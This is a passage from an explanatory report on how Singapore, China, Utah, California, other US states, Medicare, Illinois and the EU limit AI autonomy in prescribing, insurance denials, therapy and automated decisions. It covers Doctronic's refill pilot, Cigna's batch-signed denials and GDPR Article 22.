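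If the patient uses a general-purpose personal agent, Singapore's advice is much stricter. On 6 November 2026, IMDA, GovTech and the country's cybersecurity agency advised people to keep such agents away from banking, government and healthcare accounts, and not to give them passwords, one-time codes or card details, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026). The patient could still show the agent a copy of the bill and ask it to look for errors, but she would have to make the payment herself. The advice is not binding, but following it would limit the agent to "recommend" on the four-level scale.

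If the agent pays the $900 without the required authorization, neither document entitles her to a refund. In China, she would have to rely on the user agreement or other laws. A recall might protect other patients, but it would not return her $300. In Singapore, a company that deployed the agent would remain accountable under existing law. If she had connected a personal agent to her bank account herself, she might be liable for the payment, depending on the circumstances.

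## AI prescribing, banned in China and tested in Utah

Chinese rules forbid the use of AI to generate prescriptions, while the US state of Utah is testing an AI agent that may later renew them without a doctor's approval. Both the ban and the test mostly affect people with long-term conditions who need more of a drug they already take. China requires a doctor's involvement permanently, but Utah plans to phase out doctors' approval if the agent proves safe. A doctor was still approving every renewal about seven months after the pilot began in January 2026.

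### China's execution ban

China's National Health Commission and its authority for traditional medicine issued trial rules for online medical care on 8 February 2022, effective the same day. Mok (2022) reports in *Implementing Rules for Overseeing Online Diagnosis and Treatment* that the rules strictly prohibit using AI to generate prescriptions. The doctor who sees the patient must issue the prescription personally, and AI software may not take that doctor's place in a consultation.

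Local authorities have repeated the ban. Beijing's health commission included it in proposed rules for online care in 2023, and Hunan province's medical insurance authority restated it in February 2025. Hunan's may matter more to pharmacies, because the insurance authority reimburses them for insured patients' drugs.

China allows online treatment mainly for follow-up visits, after a doctor has already diagnosed a common or chronic illness. The ban on AI prescribing therefore covers even routine renewals, such as another month of the same blood pressure tablets.

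Doctors may still use AI for much of the work around a prescription. It can collect a patient's history, summarize records, suggest a diagnosis or check for dangerous drug interactions. In November 2024, Chinese health authorities published a list of 84 uses of AI in healthcare that they wanted to encourage, including helping to read medical images.

It is less clear whether AI may draft a prescription for a doctor to sign. On a strict reading, a draft is already an automatically generated prescription, so the doctor must choose the drug and dose, and the highest level of autonomy allowed to the AI is "recommend". On a looser reading, the AI may fill in the form as long as the doctor issues it, which raises the limit to "act with approval".

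### The reasons for the ban

One argument for the ban concerns legal responsibility. China's law on doctors requires them to examine patients personally before treatment, and a doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose their license, a penalty that can't be applied to software. A legislature could make the software's supplier liable instead, but a patient would then have to show which part of a complex system failed.

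Supporters also argue that patients describe their symptoms poorly and that prescribing takes clinical judgment. A patient may call chest pain "indigestion" or leave out a drug that seems unrelated. Online doctors depend on the same descriptions, but a doctor may notice an odd answer and send the patient to a hospital, while an AI system that follows a standard set of questions might not.

Sales incentives are another reason for the ban. An online pharmacy makes money only if the customer gets the drug, and some have let customers choose a prescription drug first and arranged the prescription afterwards. The 2022 rules forbid providers to supply a drug before a doctor has prescribed it. Generating prescriptions automatically would make the practice cheaper, since the pharmacy would no longer need a doctor willing to sign. Testing the AI for safety would not solve this problem, because a pharmacy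 could still set up an accurate system to approve too many sales.

The ban is hard to enforce because a signature does not show whether the doctor chose the drug. The trial rules require providers to keep records of online consultations, and provincial regulators run platforms that monitor them. Regulators could use this data to track doctors' response times and override rates, as Singapore's framework advises companies to do with their own reviewers. Beijing and Hunan may have restated the ban because some providers were ignoring it, but the restatements do not show how often regulators punish violations.

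### Utah's legal waiver

US law also reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. One of these companies is Doctronic, which offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI, for 12 months, to authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's existing prescription. The parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promises not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic follows the agreement.

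The division also promises not to discipline Doctronic's clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, if they had no direct contact with the patient. So once the AI acts alone, a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who never considered it.

The waiver does not prevent injured patients from suing. However, Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a 6 May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, because Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgment. According to Fortune (2026), the company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

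Utah cannot waive federal law. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and that some experts believe Doctronic's AI does. The company's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The pilot depends partly on the FDA not intervening, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signaled it does not plan to.

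### How the agent renews a prescription

The agreement sets out the process:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The AI checks that the name matches and looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor.
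3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor.
5. During the first phase, a doctor reviews each recommended renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

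Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not whether the drug is still safe for them. The Office's memo lists what may be missing, including kidney function, recent blood pressure readings, a new pregnancy, and notes from a specialist who told the patient to stop taking the drug. A patient may not know about these things or think to mention them.

The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or arrange a free video visit. It decided against this, partly because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. It recommended instead that Doctronic offer both options by the patient's second visit and record the reason if the patient declines. A patient who declines can still get the renewal.

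In support, the memo points out that doctors often renew prescriptions without looking closely at recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But it concedes that these comparisons are imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and missing information matters most in the long-term conditions that Doctronic handles.

### The drug list

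The list contains about 190 drugs, including statins for cholesterol, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and birth control pills. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. Fortune also reports that it excludes drugs for pain management, but the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers that are not controlled.

According to the Office's memo, the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the extra safeguards that the same memo proposes for drugs already on the list:

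| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding, other drugs and planned surgery before each renewal; require current laboratory results and regular doctor's visits |
| Prednisone, a steroid | Never renew short courses automatically; for long-term use, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
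| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

The Office proposed these safeguards after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. *Healthcare AI*, a later State of Utah slide presentation for the medical board, listed one drug as removed but did not name it.

The proposed safeguards set different limits on the AI's autonomy for different drugs. If a patient on apixaban reports unusual bruising, the AI must refer the case to a doctor, even in a phase when it could renew a statin on its own. Software can block a renewal if the patient lacks a recent blood test, but the question about bruising works only if the patient answers it correctly.

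### From approval to unattended action

The agreement gives the AI more autonomy as it handles more patients.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Act with approval |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has acted | Act autonomously |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Act autonomously |

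Press accounts of these phases differ from the agreement. Fortune reports that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, but the agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", whatever drugs they take. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as 10 percent sampling, but under the agreement, doctors review every decision in that phase and sampling begins in the third.

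The distinction matters because 250 patients is a small number for 190 drugs. If each patient renewed one drug, each drug would have an average of 1.3 patients. The state could not learn much about how the AI handles clot-preventing drugs from two or three cases. The drug list has at least nine classes, so requiring 250 renewals per class would have meant at least 2,250 reviews before the AI acted alone.

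Even a perfect result would leave room for rare errors. If *n* independent renewals contain no harmful errors, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is about

*3 / n*

For 250 renewals this is 1.2 percent, or one harmful error in 83. After the second phase, with 1,250 renewals, it falls to 0.24 percent, or about one in 417. These figures also assume that the reviewing doctors notice every error.

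In the second phase, a doctor who finds a mistake can call the patient or the pharmacy, but the patient may already have taken the drug. An unnecessary week of a statin would rarely cause harm, but a week of apixaban could seriously harm a patient with internal bleeding.

Sampling in the third phase can reveal a common fault but will miss most of the rare ones. If the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was harmful, doctors who reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent would see, on average, at most one of the ten harmful renewals. The agreement also provides for a quarterly analysis of cases that the AI referred to doctors, but this would not include a dangerous renewal that the AI had classified as routine.

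The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it does not set a score that the AI must reach before the next phase. The state later said that the AI must first show "consistent safety", which leaves the decision to officials. They can therefore respond to problems that nobody predicted, but they can also start the next phase with results they might have rejected in advance.

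### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its test. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor, for example when the patient needed a new blood test.

The first doctor to review each renewal the AI recommended agreed in 91 percent of cases, the figure given in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9 percent, that doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate in 97 percent of all cases, the figure given in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which reproduces part of the state's data sheet.

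For every 1,000 requests, these percentages would mean roughly the following:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI referred the case, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the case, and the doctor thought it was too cautious | 87 |

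The 91 percent figure is the better measure of agreement. The second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor checking the 655 renewals that the first approved might have objected to some of them.

Fortune cites a third figure, 99.2 percent, as Doctronic's rate of agreement with human clinicians. According to the company's proposal to the state, the figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, not from the pilot. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of those cases, but their leading diagnoses matched in only 81 percent. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs.

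Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind the pilot's percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 91 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

The errors known so far seem mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the Office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in each case where its doctors and the AI disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the AI found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

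### Limits of the evidence

The pilot has so far tested the AI only together with a doctor, who checked each renewal before it reached a pharmacy. If the AI recommended a dangerous renewal, the doctor could reject it before it harmed the patient, so the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the AI moves to the next phase. Even if they were honest, automation bias may have affected them, since they saw the AI's recommendation along with the case. A stronger test would have independent doctors assess the same patients without knowing the AI's recommendations. The state has since started an independent review.

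Doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on apixaban has started taking ibuprofen, which raises her risk of bleeding. She bought it without a prescription, so it does not appear in Surescripts. If the AI doesn't find out about the ibuprofen through its questions, its summary will look normal. A doctor who reads only the summary will probably approve the renewal, and the state would count that as agreement between the doctor and the AI.

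According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging for ordinary cases, but an agreement rate counts a debatable request for a blood test the same as a missed sign of internal bleeding. A system could match doctors' average agreement rate and still make a few errors that no doctor would make.

The pilot has also not yet shown that patients benefit. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Faster renewals could help these patients, but the Office had no robust evidence of this after three months and planned to measure most benefits in later phases. The Office also acknowledges in its memo that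 people who use the service may differ from other patients.

Any change to the AI would weaken the evidence further. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many referrals too cautious. In the example of 1,000 requests, the adjusted AI would be meant to approve the 87 that doctors thought it could have renewed. But it might also approve some of the 193 that did need a doctor, and the results from the first five months would not show how many.

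### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without this review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

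The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the state could cancel the pilot at any time, and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

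The reply is reasonable for the first phase but does not answer the board's main objection, which is to renewals without a clinician's assessment, as the second and third phases are meant to allow. For those phases, officials said the AI would first have to prove safe. The board and the state therefore disagree about whether agreement rates and samples can justify removing the doctor's approval.

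Other groups sided with the board. The American College of Physicians objected to any plan to let AI approve renewals on its own, noting that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wanted a clinician who "meaningfully reviews" the patient's circumstances to remain responsible for each renewal. That requirement would rule out the later phases, and also a first phase in which doctors merely clicked "approve".

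Some critics would accept AI prescribing under stricter conditions. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who criticized the pilot in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), wants AI systems to meet common standards before they practice, much as doctors must train and pass exams. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes major changes to an approved system without facing the same scrutiny again.

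Doctronic argues that its approach is already gradual, writing in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* that it will "earn the right" to operate autonomously by proving that it should. It also cites Bob Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who has said he would let AI renew his own cholesterol drug. Many doctors might accept AI renewal for a statin but refuse it for flecainide, which is a reason to let the AI act alone on a few low-risk drugs first. The agreement instead moves all the drugs on its list from one phase to the next together.

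### The pilot in late 2026

The state and the medical board have since formed a joint working group. The state has also set up an advisory group that includes doctors and researchers, and has asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

In July 2026, ABC News reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. About seven months after the January launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement's 12 months had begun when the parties signed it, so less than three months remained for the two phases in which the AI would act alone.

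The agreement was due to expire in late October 2026, but it allowed the state to grant one extension of up to 12 months. It is unclear whether the state did so. Without an extension, Doctronic would lose the waiver, and an AI renewal without a doctor's approval would again count as unlicensed practice in Utah.

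## US state laws that reserve insurance denials and therapy for clinicians

California bars health insurers from using software to refuse care as medically unnecessary, but lets them use it to approve care. More than a dozen other states have passed laws on AI in insurance reviews, and most of these also focus on denials. Illinois has a broader ban for therapy, which prohibits AI from counseling clients at all.

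### How insurers review requests for care

US health insurers may require prior authorization before a patient receives a treatment, review during a hospital stay whether it should continue, or decide after treatment whether to pay the claim. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that "utilization review" usually means the part of these reviews that determines whether care is medically necessary. Insurers also reject claims for administrative reasons, such as a plan's exclusion of a service, and many state AI laws do not cover those rejections.

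Suppose a doctor requests an MRI of a patient's knee, and the insurer's criteria require six weeks of physical therapy first. Software can search the request for evidence of the therapy and approve the scan within seconds if it finds any. Otherwise, a nurse or doctor at the insurer may need to read the file, because the patient may have a good reason for skipping the therapy.

Insurers have long used simple decision trees to approve treatments this way. Newer AI tools learn from past claims to predict whether the insurer would cover a request. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for Kansas legislators, cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 68 percent were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 12 percent were using or exploring it to deny them. The 12 percent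 figure may understate AI's influence, because insurers might not count it as an AI denial when software flags a request and a doctor then refuses it.

### What California's SB 1120 allows

SB 1120 took effect in January 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), no "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer modifies care when, for instance, it approves six of the twelve physical therapy sessions a doctor requested. The wording covers a simple matching program as well as a language model.

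Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may collect the records, compare them with the insurer's criteria and suggest an answer, but it must consider the patient's own history and may not rely solely on group data.

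On the four-level scale, software may therefore go no further than "recommend" for a denial, but it may approve care autonomously. The law is not entirely clear about approvals, because one sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and approving a scan arguably involves one. But the explicit ban lists only denials, delays and modifications, and an older part of the statute lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests that only a clinician may refuse. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the law's wording without clarifying whether software may approve care.

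The Department of Managed Health Care enforces the law for health care service plans, and the Department of Insurance enforces it for health insurers. Both can inspect the software and impose a penalty for each violation. An insurer must decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. When it refuses care, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

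### Why the ban covers only denials

California treated insurance approvals and denials differently before it regulated AI, and SB 1120 extended this approach from insurers' staff to their software. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, warned that wrongful denials could lead to "serious health consequences, and even death".

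A wrongful approval does harm too, because it wastes money, which can raise premiums, and may expose a patient to an unnecessary procedure. But the insurer pays for that mistake, so it has a reason to look for it. A wrongful denial saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals, so the insurer has less reason to correct it.

The one-way ban also lets insurers keep much of the labor savings from automation. If software approves 8,000 of 10,000 requests and a clinician spends ten minutes on each of the others, the insurer needs about 333 hours of clinicians' time, compared with 1,667 if clinicians reviewed every request. Three insurance associations nevertheless opposed the bill unless legislators removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval.

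The insurer still controls how many requests reach the clinicians. If it tightens the software's criteria, fewer patients get instant approval and more depend on a reviewer. That reviewer sees only the requests the software did not approve, and may assume something is wrong with each one.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated PXDX, a system at the insurer Cigna in which doctors signed denials without opening patients' files. The system was more than a decade old and used a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim included a test or procedure that the list did not match to the patient's illness, the software marked the claim for denial. A doctor then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

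Company records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would have left her less than ten seconds per claim even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician, and the test had confirmed a deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records did not show a previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

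The system made it profitable to deny cheap claims. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Cigna had been paying for the test without a real review because the review would have cost more than that. If a rule had forced doctors to read each file, Cigna would probably have kept paying for the test.

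Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said that it had built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from receiving care. An unexpected bill might still lead a patient to avoid the next test.

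At the time, many states required a doctor to review medical denials, and Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature. Under SB 1120, the same practice would be illegal in California because the doctor must consider the patient's history. As with China's ban on AI prescribing, the signature alone would not reveal a violation, but Cigna's monthly scorecards, which counted the PXDX cases each doctor handled, would have been enough to raise suspicion.

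Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. UnitedHealthcare faces a similar suit in Minnesota over an AI model that allegedly cut short payment for elderly patients' care. In February 2025, the Minnesota court let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. KFF reported in May 2026 that lawsuits over algorithmic denials were still pending.

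### How other states' laws differ

At least 14 states had enacted laws on AI in health insurance reviews by late 2026. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven from that year, in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington, and six earlier ones in California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) adds Minnesota. Indiana would be the fifteenth, but its law concerns "downcoding", in which an insurer pays a claim at a cheaper billing code than the doctor submitted. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah do not take effect until January 2027, and the Illinois law, which is also about downcoding, takes effect a year later.

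The laws restrict software to different degrees:

| Rule | Examples | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Software may not make the denial | California, Texas | Recommend a denial in California; only administrative support and fraud detection in Texas |
| Software may not be the sole basis for a denial | Alabama, Georgia, Iowa, Nebraska | Recommend a denial that a person then confirms |
| The reviewer must use independent medical judgment | Arizona, Utah | Inform the reviewer's judgment |
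| A person must review any downcoding | Illinois, Indiana | Flag claims for review |

A rule against using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial is the easiest to satisfy with a signature, because an insurer could argue that a doctor who clicked "deny" supplied a second basis, however brief the review. Arizona's law is harder to evade because it requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation, according to the American Medical Association. Many state bills require human sign-off without specifying how thorough the review must be, according to Daniel Schwarcz, a University of Minnesota law professor cited by PYMNTS.

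Some states also monitor denials. Washington requires annual reports on denials that involved AI. Maryland requires quarterly reports on denials of all kinds, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. These reports could reveal a system like PXDX even if a doctor signed every denial.

State laws do not protect everyone with private insurance. Most workers with employer coverage are in "self-insured" plans, in which the employer pays the claims, and federal law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules. The plans must instead meet a federal standard of "full and fair" review, and the government has not explained how this applies to AI. But the US Labor Department sued a company that ran such plans, alleging that it denied claims in bulk without individual review. The company settled and set up a fund to compensate patients.

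### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The federal government is also testing a one-way ban in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction) pilot began in January 2026 and is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to Original Medicare, which the government runs directly and which previously required prior authorization for only a few services. According to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims*, the pilot covered 13 types of service after officials delayed two others in April.

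In a pilot, technology companies use AI to check whether a requested treatment meets Medicare's criteria. A clinician must review every potential denial, as the law firm Katten explains, but need not review approvals. In this respect the pilot resembles the state laws. The difference is that Medicare pays the companies only a percentage of the money their reviews save, so they earn more when they deny more.

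Medicare tries to offset this incentive. It audits the companies' decisions, can penalize companies for inaccurate ones and can remove a company with a high error rate. Under payment rules from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a company receives nothing for a denial that a patient or doctor successfully appeals. It must also cover the cost of reviewing a request again if the doctor resubmits it.

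The appeal rule helps only if people appeal. Suppose a company earns $400 for each denial and wrongly denies 100 requests. If patients win appeals on five of them, the company still keeps $38,000, so the audits have to find most of the other 95. The American Hospital Association (AHA) recommended a flat fee instead, which would remove the reward for denials. It also objected that patients could not appeal a refused authorization directly and that doctors could only resubmit the request or discuss it with the company.

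A rule about denials also does not prevent delays. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that some companies' online portals were not ready, and that requests sent another way might take longer than 72 hours. Such a delay can harm a patient even if nobody has refused the treatment. Members of Congress have since moved to repeal the pilot.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois restricts AI in therapy regardless of the outcome for the patient. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public in the state, including through AI. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

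Therapists can still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for support such as preparing notes. If they use it to record or transcribe a session, the client must consent in writing. The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. The state's professional regulator can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation.

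The Act therefore sets different caps for different tasks. For a treatment plan, the cap is "act with approval". For a conversation with a client, the Act excludes AI altogether, even if a therapist watches every message. One reason is that a therapist cannot undo the effect of a harmful reply once the client has read it. Approving each message first would prevent that, but it would use up most of the time a chatbot saves.

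The main objection to reserving therapy for clinicians is that people who cannot afford a human therapist, or who face a long wait, may get no therapy at all. Patients lose nothing, except perhaps some time, when insurers cannot automate denials. The exemption for products that do not claim to be therapy may also lead people to confide in general-purpose chatbots, which can have fewer safeguards than a tool designed for mental health. The strength of this objection depends on whether AI therapy works and how often it causes harm, and a complete ban makes both harder to find out.

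Other states have copied Illinois or looked for a compromise. According to Manatt Health, laws in Colorado and Maine draw heavily on the Illinois model. Colorado also bars insurers from paying for psychotherapy by AI. Vermont allows mental health professionals to use AI tools if they review and approve the services. Its law also exempts supervised research, which could produce some of the missing evidence.

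California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, with an exception that would have let some AI tools talk to clients. The California Legislature's *SB 903 (Padilla)* would have required these tools to comply with federal privacy law and with federal guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software. The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in autumn 2026 but signed another, AB 1979. From January 2027, AB 1979 will require clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgment when they use AI recommendations, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

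## The European right to a human decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organizations in every sector, from lending to hiring to welfare, to let software alone make an important decision about a person, with three exceptions. Unlike California's rule for health insurers, which covers only denials, Article 22 also covers favorable decisions. People rarely complain about these, but they are covered because a decision such as granting a loan has legal effects too.

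### "Solely" automated and "similarly" significant

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had to claim this right. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it (the law firm Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

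A decision has legal effects if, for instance, it cancels a contract or refuses a benefit someone is legally entitled to. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant decisions: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Most advertising falls below this threshold. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* that a company that tailors its marketing to a customer's profile is making a decision about them. But Article 22 restricts this only if no human is involved and the effect is significant.

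Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a bank cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Cigna's batch-signed denials would fail this test. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was more than symbolic.

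### Three exceptions and their safeguards

An organization may leave a significant decision to software if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are tighter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. Software may base a decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in both cases.

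Under the exceptions to Article 22, an agent can refuse a loan without human review, and an employee looks at the case only if the applicant asks. The article therefore prohibits automatic execution of some decisions and gives people a right to appeal others. The exception an organization chooses largely determines which protection a customer gets.

Companies can use two exceptions without a special law, contractual necessity and consent, and both are open to dispute. A bank that promises 20,000 applicants an answer within a minute can argue that automation is necessary for its contracts, but a bank with 50 applicants a day would find that harder because its staff could read the files. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who has to accept automation or go without a loan has little choice. A company that wrongly relies on either exception risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent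 of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Why the law wants a person involved

The idea is older than the GDPR. A French law of 1978 already barred public bodies and companies from judging a person's behavior solely from an automated profile, and an EU directive extended a similar rule across the Union in 1995. While drafting that directive, the European Commission warned that human decision-makers may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software because it looks objective, a problem now called automation bias.

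The most common argument for Article 22 is about dignity. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes the rule as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". A credit score places an applicant in a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. She may have missed two payments because she was in the hospital, but the score doesn't take that into account. A loan officer who learns the reason can judge the applicant on her own conduct instead of her group's.

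However, loan officers also rely on rules of thumb, and a model that uses 300 facts about an applicant may describe her more accurately than an officer who uses three. Defenders of the rule can reply that dignity requires a person to answer for the decision, however accurate it is. If they are right, the argument does not weaken as models improve, unlike the case for banning AI prescriptions, which rests partly on the risk of error. But the argument is weak for minor decisions, and it is hard to reconcile with the contract exception, which lets a company automate for practical reasons.

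Supporters also argue that people should have a chance to be heard before someone decides against them, as courts and public authorities have long required. An agent could ask the applicant about the missed payments and reconsider, perhaps more patiently than a busy officer would. That may be enough if a hearing is only meant to correct the facts, but it is not enough if a hearing is also a form of respect that only another person can show.

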